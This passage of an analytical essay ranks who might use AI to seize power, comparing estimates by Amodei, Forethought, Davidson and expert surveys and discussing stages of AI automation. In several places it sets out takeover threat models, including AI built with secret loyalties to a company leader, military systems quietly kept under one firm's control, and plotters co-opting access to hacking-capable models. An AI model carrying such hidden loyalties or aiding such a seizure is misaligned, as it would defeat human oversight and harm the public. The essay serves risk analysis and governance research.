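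The OECD recommends checking whether a ranking stays the same when the scale changes, as well as when the rule changes. Dividing every score in a column by the highest score in that column can't change the order of the products, because it divides them all by the same number. It could change the order of the sums or of the lowest scores, but here it changes neither.

Uncertainty in the estimates matters more than any of this. The company leader's product would be 0.003 per cent if all three figures were at the bottom of their ranges and 1.5 per cent, or 500 times as much, if all were at the top. The National Research Council considered uncertainty of a factor of 3 to 10 fairly normal in mature risk assessments. The executive's product runs from 0.2 to 9 per cent and the party leader's from 0.8 to 19 per cent, so the order of these two is much less secure than the table suggests. The executive's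 lead over the company leader is firmer, because the executive's middle figure is above the top of the company leader's range.

The executive's lead over the company leader depends on which seizures are counted. The historical rate covers all self-coups, most of which have had nothing to do with AI, while a company leader's attempt would rely on AI by definition. If only a third of the executive's successful seizures depended on AI, the executive's figure would fall from 2.4 to 0.8 per cent. The company leader would catch up only if that share fell to about one in nine.

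There are also five company leaders but only one American president. If each company leader has a 0.27 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1.3 per cent, just below the AI Futures Project's lowest estimate of 1.4 per cent. So company leaders as a group rank above any single coalition, and they might rank above the executive once the analyst removes the self-coups that don't depend on AI.

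The most important single judgement is the executive's opportunity. An analyst who trusts Congress, the courts and the officer corps to stop nearly any attempt might put it at 4.5 per cent instead of 40, which would bring the executive level with one company leader. UNDP offers a tool that lets readers choose their own indicators and weights for its index. Anyone who publishes a ranking of candidates could do the same with a spreadsheet, so that a reader who disagrees about Congress can change the figure for the executive's opportunity and see how the ranking changes.

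## How published rankings weigh the factors

Ranking a ruling party leader first and a national executive second took a lot of guesswork, so this section compares that order with other people's published rankings. The comparison needs care because some of them rank governments, others rank risks, and one proposed index would measure power but not what anyone wants to do with it.

### Amodei's order of severity

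The fullest ranking is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Amodei, the head of an AI company. It lists four kinds of actor that might misuse AI to seize power, in order of severity.

He put the Chinese Communist Party first. He considers China second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it, and its government already uses AI for surveillance, including of the Uyghurs. He put democracies that are competitive in AI next. They normally have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own people. In the United States, for example, the Fourth Amendment limits searches and the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of soldiers as police. But AI tools take so few people to run that a government might get around such safeguards, which some democracies are already letting erode.

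Non-democratic countries that host large data centres but have no frontier developer come third. Their governments could seize the data centres and use the AI running in them. AI companies come last. They have the chips, models and expertise, and some reach many millions of people every day, but they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

Amodei said he worried about whoever has the most access to AI, starts with the most political power, or has a history of repression. Taken literally, "or" means that ranking high on one criterion is enough to cause concern, so each actor's overall score would be its highest score on any of the three. The table tests this reading with invented scores from 0 to 3, chosen to fit his comments.

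| | AI access | Political power | History of repression | Highest score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Democracies competitive in AI | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Non-democracies with large data centres | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| AI companies | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

All four tie if they are ranked by their highest score, so "or" can't produce Amodei's order, but adding the scores does. His explanation also suggests a combination, since he singles out China as the country that most combines AI ability, autocracy and high-tech surveillance. Multiplying the scores gives the same order, but companies would then score zero because they have no history of repression, which doesn't fit his view that they deserve a lot of scrutiny.

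Leaving out one criterion at a time shows how much each contributes. Without the history of repression, democracies would lead China by 6 to 5. Without political power, companies would tie with the data-centre states. Without AI access, the data-centre states would pass the democracies. These scores are rough, and other readers would choose different ones, but they suggest where disagreements come from. Someone who thinks the United States belongs above China probably gives less weight to repression, and someone who would move companies up probably gives less weight to political power.

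AI access and political power are both means. A history of repression is evidence of motive because it consists of actions, not just words. Amodei also considers opportunity in his reasoning, though it isn't one of his criteria. For example, he says that much of what a company would have to do to concentrate power would be illegal or very suspicious.

An analyst could easily count China's surveillance system more than once. The cameras and software are means, using them against dissidents is evidence of motive, and the lack of independent courts to stop that use is opportunity. All three points are valid, but the analyst should write down which fact supports which score, so that a general impression of repressiveness doesn't raise all three scores.

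"Severity" is also ambiguous, since it can mean likelihood or harm. Amodei seems to mean likelihood when he says that China has the clearest path to AI-enabled totalitarianism, but his fear of a global dictatorship is about harm. He says that nothing in the essay is meant to communicate likelihood, so his order should not be taken as a list of probabilities.

### Why data-centre states outrank AI companies

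Amodei ranks countries that can't build frontier AI above companies that can. He looks first at those who are already powerful because he sees seizing power as becoming strong enough to overcome everyone else. A government can send police to take over a data centre, but a company has no similar way to take over an army.

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of a government order. That supports part of this argument, because it shows that the American government can overrule an American company, but not that a government with rented chips on its territory is more dangerous than the company that trained the model. Such a government would get a model that the developer could soon surpass. Amodei concedes that seized data centres wouldn't let a country advance the frontier, and that they pose little risk unless they are very large.

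His forecasts also seem inconsistent with ranking companies last. He thinks AI may be only a year or two from building its own successors without help, after which the leader could pull further ahead with each generation. He concludes that no authoritarian country should get there first. But in the United States, this would happen inside a company. If the lead is as decisive as he fears, access to AI should count for more and companies should rank higher, unless the government takes control of them first.

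His entry on companies mentions one route to power, using AI products to brainwash customers. It leaves out secret loyalties, which Forethought considers the special danger from people who run AI projects. Secret loyalties would be another reason to rank companies higher.

Amodei calls it "somewhat awkward" to discuss AI companies as the chief executive of one. Almost any head of an AI company would rank governments as more dangerous than companies, whether or not they were, so his ranking companies last is weak evidence that they belong there. He also has a commercial interest in ranking China first, because Chinese developers compete with Anthropic and he uses the danger from China to argue against selling it chips.

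Some of what he wrote was less convenient for him. He said that ordinary corporate governance was probably inadequate, and suggested that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability. He also called domestic mass surveillance with AI a red line for democracies. About a month later, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms, a costly decision that is good evidence he meant it.

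### Forethought's three offices

Forethought names the heads of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely coup leaders, but doesn't rank them. It chose them mainly because their positions could give them command of obedient AI.

Motive plays a small part in this choice, partly because a leader can have everyday reasons for wanting obedient AI long before thinking of a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, some engineers at an AI project want ethical limits on the AI that will replace senior staff. Managers, who may have no interest in power, object that the limits would harm productivity, and they win. The AI will then follow any legal instruction, so someone may later be able to have it plant a secret loyalty.

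Forethought also says its account of the danger doesn't depend on a country's political system. A president with strong courts and a dictator with none both count as heads of state. Amodei treats this difference as one of the main reasons for ranking one government above another.

On the other hand, Forethought distinguishes between people whom Amodei groups together. His entry for democracies would include a president, the generals who might overthrow that president, and the legislators whom either might shut out. He does say his main fear about autonomous weapons is too few "fingers on the button", but he doesn't identify in his list who those few people might be.

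Forethought's list doesn't need an order because its purpose is to recommend safeguards. For example, buying military AI from several suppliers would help against all three kinds of leader. But someone who could adopt only one safeguard would need to know which leader to worry about most. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* is also unranked. It covers AI developers and military leaders, and mentions hostile foreign governments among those who might exploit automated weapons.

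### Davidson's estimates

Tom Davidson of Forethought was asked on the AXRP podcast which AI-enabled coups were most likely. He said that countries that were already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, were at very large risk of one by the executive, and that their rulers had already completed perhaps half of the steps. He added that AI might entrench China's existing system without anything people would call a coup.

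He put the figure for the United States at 10 per cent, which he called "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that very few companies would develop superintelligent AI, that the government could gain a lot of control over this AI if it tried, and that chief executives would use AI to gain a little more influence. As an example of the last, he said Elon Musk was altering the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok to make it promote political views Musk liked.

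Davidson was less sure about two further steps. An executive might not attempt a secret loyalty, either because it seemed too extreme or because new checks had made it too hard by then. If an executive did attempt it, the plan might fail. He suggested a probability of about 40 per cent for each step, which gives 16 per cent for both. For the final estimate to be 10 per cent, the "fairly likely" conditions must have a combined probability of about 62 per cent.

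He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, because either a company or the executive could stage a coup. If each had a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 19 per cent if they were independent and 20 per cent if they could never both succeed. It would be 10 per cent only if both always succeeded in the same circumstances. His reasoning therefore supports any figure from 10 to 20 per cent.

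The middle estimates above for the American president, five company leaders, one commander and one coalition add up to about 4 per cent over ten years, compared with Davidson's 40 per cent. Davidson set no deadline, which may explain some of the gap. Motive probably doesn't explain much of it. If all five company leaders get a good opening and each then has an 8.5 per cent chance of trying, the chance that at least one tries is 36 per cent. That is close to Davidson's figure, although his also allows for new checks. The larger difference is in opportunity, since the estimates above give each leader only about a 12 per cent chance of a good opening by 2036.

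Davidson described a serious obstacle for company leaders. He thinks an army would probably run its drones and robots on hundreds of specialised systems rather than a single general-purpose model. A company's secretly loyal AI would have to help design these systems so that they all remained under its control. Contractors might notice the flaws, and military security staff would already be looking for Chinese sabotage. A head of state who can openly demand loyal systems has less need to conceal their loyalty.

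Davidson considers the United States the most important case, even though he thinks a coup is more likely in China or Russia. American companies now compete to sell AI abroad, which keeps prices down, and many powerful Americans favour trade and democracy. A dictator could force the companies to charge other countries extortionate prices and could use America's lead in AI to dominate them. Davidson also points out that the importance of a coup in a weaker country depends on one's values. Such a coup might make little difference to who controls the very long-term future, but it would be awful for the people living there.

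### Two proposals for measuring danger and power

In 2023 two junior researchers proposed scoring and ranking actors by how dangerous their preferences are, how willing they are to act on them, and what resources they have, but didn't produce a ranking. They did order four neglected scenarios by likelihood, using only their intuition, and put the open release of a powerful model first.

Scoring preference and willingness separately is better than giving motive a single score, because many people with extreme views never act on them. Suppose 20 per cent of a group would like to rule without checks, but only one in ten of them would break the law to do it. A motive score based on preference alone would be ten times too high. The researchers also warn that resources can change faster than the other factors, since a small group might gain a rich backer or steal a powerful model overnight.

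Their scheme has no separate score for opportunity, although it covers how each actor would get hold of the AI. Its scope is also much broader than concentration of power. A wish for human extinction is among the worst preferences on its scale, so a doomsday cult would score near the top for preference even if it had no plausible way to govern.

The proposed AI Power Disparity Index would measure power without scoring anyone's motives. It defines power as a relation in which one actor's wishes affect what another does, or is inclined to do, in the direction the first actor wants. For each pair of actors, A and B, it would record A's resources, how A can use them, which of B's actions A can affect, how much A changes the probability of each action, and what each gives up in the process. Most of these dimensions come from a framework the political scientist Robert Dahl published in 1957.

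Suppose a company has a 2 per cent chance of withdrawing a model this month, and a government order would raise that to 97 per cent. The government's power over that decision is 95 percentage points. If a university's request would raise the chance only to 3 per cent, the university's power is one percentage point. This measure helps in judging means because it includes what an actor can get others to do, as well as what the actor owns.

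The designers warn against combining an actor's different kinds of power into a single total, since they may not be comparable. They recommend choosing the measures by the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views after each round. Their initial conclusion, based on trends such as growing private investment, is that the technology sector is gaining power relative to government, universities and civil society.

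The index would need finer categories to help with this ranking. If a president used AI to overpower the legislature, power would move within the government, and a single entry for government might not change. The designers say the final version could divide the technology sector into separate actors. Dividing the government in the same way would do more to help detect a self-coup.

### What surveys have asked

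Recent surveys have not directly asked experts which actors they fear. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated risks instead. They gave the centralisation of power an average severity of 3.47 out of 5 and an 18 per cent likelihood of catastrophic harm. Competition between AI developers or states got 3.49 and 16.6 per cent. The margins of error for the two likelihoods overlap almost completely, so their order means little. The centralisation category also includes economic inequality, so the 18 per cent isn't an estimate of the chance that someone will seize power.

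The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts. Almost 70 per cent expected frontier AI labs to be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035, and 75 per cent expected non-state actors to gain leverage over the state. Respondents also worried that labs would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

These answers are a modest reason to rank companies higher than Amodei did. But the question covered only non-state actors, so it can't show whether companies are more dangerous than governments, and a company can want leverage over its regulator without wanting to run the country. CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* also reports that respondents saw an agreement between the United States and China, whose governments are in the top two groups on Amodei's list, as the most likely way to get broad and binding rules on AI.

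Americans seem wary of technology executives, though not because of AI in particular. YouGov's *How much power do billionaires and workers have* (2026) reports a May poll of 2,170 adult citizens. Among both Democrats and Republicans, more people wanted tech executives to have less power than wanted them to have more, and the same was true of bankers and Hollywood executives. The poll is weak evidence about who is dangerous, but it suggests that a company leader who openly tried to take power would start with little public sympathy.

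### Repression at home and danger abroad

One critic of Amodei's essay objects that repression at home doesn't make a government a threat to other countries, so Americans should ask whether China is aggressive rather than whether it is autocratic. Another commentator thinks the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on other nations.

Amodei agrees that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI, and argues this is bad enough even if China never conquers anyone. Several powers with equally good AI might hold one another back, but each could still repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI to defend itself. He compares this to the rival dictatorships in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He also thinks any country with much better AI than the rest could dominate them.

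Amodei's argument about repression is convincing as a basis for ranking who might concentrate power. More than a billion people live in China, and a government's past treatment of its citizens is good evidence of how it will treat them with better tools. His argument about foreign domination supports his ranking less well, because it applies to any country with a large lead, and the United States leads now. Davidson's point that rival groups inside a democracy would restrain its foreign policy supports Amodei's ranking somewhat, but only while those groups keep their power.

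An analyst can answer the objection by scoring harm at home and harm abroad separately. Repression is relevant to the first score, but past wars, threats and treatment of weaker neighbours are better evidence for the second. China might then rank first on one score but not the other.

The critic also complains that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, and that treating China as an enemy could speed up the arms race he fears. Amodei answers that authoritarian countries would carry on even if democracies stopped, because nobody could enforce an agreement. He may be right about enforcement, but a ranking that frightens the country at the top could still give its leaders a stronger motive to act.

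*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) calls into question using regime type as a factor at all. It compares AI systems in different kinds of regime and finds that the features that help authoritarian rule don't correspond neatly to the type of political system. These features include centralised data, gaps in oversight and the merging of administrative and military infrastructure. They don't depend on advanced or highly accurate AI, which is a reason to worry more about countries without frontier developers. However, these findings about the tools don't show that an elected leader is as likely as a dictator to use them to stay in power, or that courts would be equally unable to intervene in both cases.

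### Disasters that nobody plans

A list of actors may also miss the most likely kind of disaster. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, sorts bad outcomes into families, such as misuse of AI, loss of control over it and concentration of power, but doesn't rank the people who might cause them. He guesses that if AI turns out badly, it will be through a "hot mess" of many causes. He compares this with the First World War, which none of the countries involved intended to become a four-year global conflict.

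In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and a terrorist group then uses it in an attack. The government panics and stops the general release of new models, so only the labs and national security agencies can use the best ones. China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side is tempted to strike first.

In Barak's story, a few executives and officials come to have exclusive access to frontier AI, though nobody sets out to rule. That would give several candidates at once a much better opportunity to concentrate power. Barak also observes that the American executive has adapted to AI much faster than the legislature and the courts have, so they may be unable to check it. An analyst can use both points when judging opportunity without accepting his guess about which disaster is most likely.

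### The lists compared

Amodei and Davidson both put China ahead of the United States, as do the estimates for China's party leader and the US president. Only Davidson multiplied probabilities, but all three rely heavily on the fact that an autocratic ruler already faces few checks, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

| List | What it orders | Means | Motive | Opportunity | How it combines them |
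|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Governments and companies, by severity | AI access and political power | History of repression | Only in the reasons given | "Or" in the wording, a combination in practice |
| Forethought | Nothing; it names three kinds of leader | Authority and access to AI | Little weight | Clear openings and weak oversight | No scoring rule |
| Davidson on AXRP | Countries, by likelihood of a coup | Whether the plan would work | Whether an executive would go that far | Few checks on rulers and companies | Multiplies two doubtful steps |
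| The 2023 scheme | Actors, in principle | Resources | Preferences and willingness | No separate score | No rule chosen |
| AI Power Disparity Index | Power between pairs of actors | Resources and ways of using them | None | Partly, through the cost of resisting | Keeps the dimensions separate |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Risks, by severity and likelihood | No separate score | No separate score | No separate score | Experts' overall judgement |
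| CFR | Non-state actors, by expected power | Leverage over states | None | No separate score | Share of experts who agree |
| Barak | Nothing; it groups bad outcomes | Unequal access to computing power | Little weight | Slow courts and legislatures | No scoring rule |

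## Updating the ranking as AI develops

Several of the lists in that table are already out of date. Forethought named its three kinds of leader in April 2025, more than a year before the US government began to decide who could use new models early. Amodei published his ranking in January 2026, when no American agency had forced a frontier model off the market. A ranking needs a date because it can become wrong even if it was correct when published.

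The date affects the estimate most for AI company leaders. The earlier assessment put their chance of success at less than 1 per cent with today's systems, but 5 to 50 per cent by 2036. The length of each phase of development also matters. Suppose company leaders together have a 1 per cent chance of taking power in each year that companies are automating AI research, and a 0.1 per cent chance in any other year. If the automation takes six months, their total chance over ten years is about 1.4 per cent. If it takes four years, the total is about 4.5 per cent.

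### Four stages of automation

Rulers have always depended on other people, so it makes sense to divide AI's development by which people it can replace.

| Stage | Whom AI can replace | Factor that changes most | Who rises | Who falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Nobody entirely; it speeds up human staff | Means, slightly, for anyone with good access | Governments that already watch their citizens closely | Hardly anyone |
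| Automated AI research | The people who build the next AI | Opportunity, for AI company leaders | Company leaders and officials allied with them | Individual engineers; governments without a frontier company |
| Automated armies and administration | Soldiers and civil servants | Means and opportunity, for whoever the systems obey | Heads of state, party leaders and some commanders | Commanders whom the systems bypass; most company leaders |
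| Automated industry | Workers in factories, mines and power stations | Means, for whoever controls production | Governments with a large industrial base; owners of robot factories | Anyone whose only asset is a good model |

During the assistance stage, a president who wants to close a legislature still needs soldiers, and a chief executive who wants to corrupt a model still needs engineers. Past coups and self-coups therefore remain a fair guide to the ranking, so ruling party leaders and national executives stay at the top.

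Automating AI research removes colleagues who might notice or refuse, which helps the person running the company. It doesn't give that person an army.

Automating armies and administration helps heads of state more. Forethought imagines a popular president who puts AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it prioritize his directives. Officials resign in protest, but he had already planned to replace them. Commanders may gain or lose power. A general's power comes partly from soldiers who know him and follow his orders, and he loses that source of power if drones take their orders directly from the president's office. Most company leaders fall in the ranking at this stage because they have no authority over the new forces, but one who had secretly built loyalty to himself into those forces would rise.

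Once AI can run industry, strikes no longer threaten a ruler, and having the best model may matter less than having the most factories. If one side's AI designs drones that are twice as effective, but the other side's factories build five times as many, the side with the better model is well behind. A country or company with a slightly worse model and far more electricity could then be more dangerous than one with the best model.

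Several stages may arrive at once. Forethought points out that AI able to do research on both software and hardware could speed up its own progress so much that the other dangerous abilities appear at around the same time. Countries will also move at different speeds, so the analyst should record a stage for each army, ministry and company on the list.

### Why company leaders could rise first

A small lead becomes a bigger advantage as companies automate their research. If a rival reaches every milestone three months after the leading company, it is three months of progress behind at the old pace. If research at both companies runs ten times as fast, the same three-month gap amounts to thirty months of progress at the old pace. The rival's auditors would then be testing a leading system far more capable than their own company's.

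Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a company's research now runs without people, or who gives the AI its instructions. A government can't observe these things from outside the way it can count soldiers or watch a data centre by satellite.

This period may not last, and a leader who expects to lose control can have a stronger motive to act just when his opportunity is greatest. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the chief executive acts within weeks because officials have started to call for more oversight.

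### The case that governments will take control first

The rival view is that company leaders will never get this chance, because a government that sees a private company building something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal will nationalise or license the company long before it can resist. Ruling party leaders and national executives would then keep the top two places throughout.

As a precedent, the AI Futures Project cites J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and lost his security clearance once the government no longer needed him. In one ending of its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, the American government partly nationalises AI in time, and the company's chief executive becomes only one of several members of an oversight committee. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly a real government can act.

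Nationalisation would mostly shift the risk from company leaders to the American executive rather than reduce it. The earlier estimates of the chance of a successful seizure over ten years were 2.4 per cent for the executive and about 1.3 per cent for the five company leaders combined. Suppose nationalisation cut the company leaders' total to 0.3 per cent but raised the executive's means from 40 to 60 per cent. The executive's figure would rise to 3.6 per cent, and the combined total would rise from 3.7 to 3.9 per cent. The ranking would also need a new entry for the head of the national project, who might be one of the same chief executives.

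The rival view is convincing for China, where the party can already direct companies. It is less convincing for the United States, because the government has to know when to step in. In June it acted on a specific complaint about a model already available to the public. A company that had automated its research might not be selling anything that would prompt such a complaint. Government control could also come too late, as it does in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

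In both views, the executive still ranks above any one company leader. The views differ on whether company leaders as a group could overtake him for a year or two, which depends largely on how much the government knows about what happens inside the companies.

### Where AI stood in December 2026

The best outside evidence about automated research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

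The estimate that progress has doubled in speed is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main benchmark showed a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that would let readers check.

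*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the evaluators confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration and found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back. AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, but Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon.

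Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much the effective amount of research labour would have to grow to double the pace of AI progress. Progress depends on both algorithms and computing power, so if only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, and computing power stays on its previous trend, effective labour has to rise by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Because easy discoveries also run out sooner, she suggests about ten times, but warns that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

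If she is right, Anthropic's researchers may have more leverage over their leaders than they used to. As long as AI needs a researcher to direct it, the company loses about ten days' worth of work for every day that researcher refuses to work. Researchers lose this leverage only when AI can do the work without them. So an analyst shouldn't treat staff as a weaker check just because AI writes more of the code.

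OpenAI's figures suggest that AI still needs human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

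These rates matter for secret projects, because a leader with something to hide can't ask a colleague to fix what the AI gets wrong. A plan that needed five tasks in a row, each with a 46 per cent chance of success, would have a 2 per cent chance of succeeding. At 79 per cent per task, it would have a 31 per cent chance. Agents can try again after a failure, which would raise these chances, but only if the AI or its user noticed the failure. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher and said that people still set research priorities and decided whether to deploy systems.

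Google DeepMind reported less change. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI had automated some parts of the work. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) adds that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. Yet on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in AI's growing capabilities. Both the safety report and Kavukcuoglu could be right if AI's help has kept progress at its usual pace while new ideas became harder to find.

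On this evidence, AI development in December 2026 is late in the assistance stage, with at least one company starting to automate its research. Armies, ministries and factories are much further behind. This justifies raising company leaders' opportunity scores, but only moderately. If the chance of a good opening rose from 11.5 to 15 per cent, a typical company leader's chance of a successful seizure would rise from 0.27 to 0.35 per cent. That would move him past the small coalition, at 0.30 per cent, into third place, still far behind the executive.

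### Hacking ability and control of access

AI can already do some of the hacking that a usurper would want. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks, and could find and exploit software vulnerabilities without human help.

This raises the means of anyone who can use such models without safeguards. The increase would be much larger if armies relied on AI, because a hacker could then take over weapons as well as disable computers. A candidate's means can therefore grow even if their own AI doesn't improve, because other people automate things worth hacking.

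Earlier in 2026, a writer on AI governance drew two conclusions about coups from Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release to the public. One was that fewer people could now cause serious disruption at a critical moment. The other was that Project Glasswing left one company deciding who could defend themselves. Through this project, Anthropic gave selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, access to Mythos so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their systems. The writer thought this was sensible, but plotters would have good reason to pressure, co-opt or infiltrate whoever controlled access.

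The point about access is stronger than the point about disruption, since people who can shut down a bank or a power station still can't make anyone obey them. The point about access also doesn't depend on further progress in AI, and it applies to the US government too, because since June the government has influenced who gets new models early. The list of candidates should therefore include the officials who choose trusted partners and the company staff who approve accounts, even if neither group wants to rule. A plotter who controlled one of them could gain privileged access without holding high office.

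The writer also expected other companies to catch up quickly. If they do, a plotter will have more people to approach. If each of four companies independently had a 5 per cent chance of giving in to pressure, the chance that at least one would give in would be about 19 per cent. But the plotter's opponents could get equally good defences from any of the four, so access would be less useful to the plotter.

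### How widely frontier AI will spread by 2035

Whether company leaders rise much further in the ranking depends on how many organisations can build frontier AI. CFR surveyed more than 350 experts between April and June 2026, asking whether two or three actors or dozens would be able to build it by 2035. Of those experts, 46 per cent leaned towards two or three and 54 per cent towards dozens. Only about a tenth answered near the middle of the scale.

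An average would hide that split. Suppose a company leader has a 20 per cent chance of a good opening if frontier AI stays concentrated and a 3 per cent chance if it spreads, the two ends of the range given earlier. Weighted by the experts' answers, the average is about 11 per cent, close to the middle figure in the ranking. But with the other estimates unchanged, his chance of a successful seizure is 0.47 per cent if AI stays concentrated, which puts him third, and 0.07 per cent if it spreads, which puts him last, so it would be better to publish both rankings.

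The survey is weak evidence about which case is more likely. Most respondents lived in North America, and only 39 per cent rated themselves as familiar with AI's technical development. Answers also varied widely by age, with 61 per cent of those aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration, compared with 32 per cent of those aged 65 or older.

The experts agreed more about what would change their minds. Over 60 per cent said that nationalising a frontier lab would concentrate capability, and 53 per cent said the same of a conflict between the United States and China. More than 65 per cent thought that a major open-source frontier model release, which anyone could download and run, would spread capability.

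### When to make a new ranking

Some events change a factor so much that the analyst should revise the whole list, because a gain for one candidate often affects the others:

- An outside evaluator finds that a company can carry on its AI research without most of its staff.
- One company's internal models pull more than six months ahead of every rival's.
- A government nationalises a frontier lab, merges several of them or gains a say over how they train their models.
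- An army deploys enough autonomous weapons to hold a capital city, or changes whose orders those weapons obey.
- A ministry replaces most of the officials who could refuse an order with AI.
- Auditors find a secret loyalty in a model that a government or army already uses.
- A leader postpones an election, ignores a court or gains new emergency powers.
- War breaks out between countries with frontier AI, or becomes likely.
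- Someone releases an open model that is close to the frontier.

The analyst should not rely on companies to announce the first of these. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. A company that sets its own threshold also has a lot of freedom to decide when it has crossed it.

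A new model is usually a bad reason to revise the ranking. The original estimates should already have allowed for expected progress, so only a surprise should change them. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, according to The News International, and an analyst who revised the ranking after each one would have done so about every nine days. Even small revisions add up, since raising company leaders' scores by a tenth after each of twelve releases would triple them, even if every model was about as good as the analyst had expected.

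A public release also gives the same model to a candidate's opponents, which limits how much it can change anyone's relative position. The analyst can log each release and review the full ranking every six months, or sooner if something on the list happens. If a release reveals that a company had kept a far stronger model to itself for months, the analyst needs to review the ranking immediately and find out who was using the model during that time, and for what.
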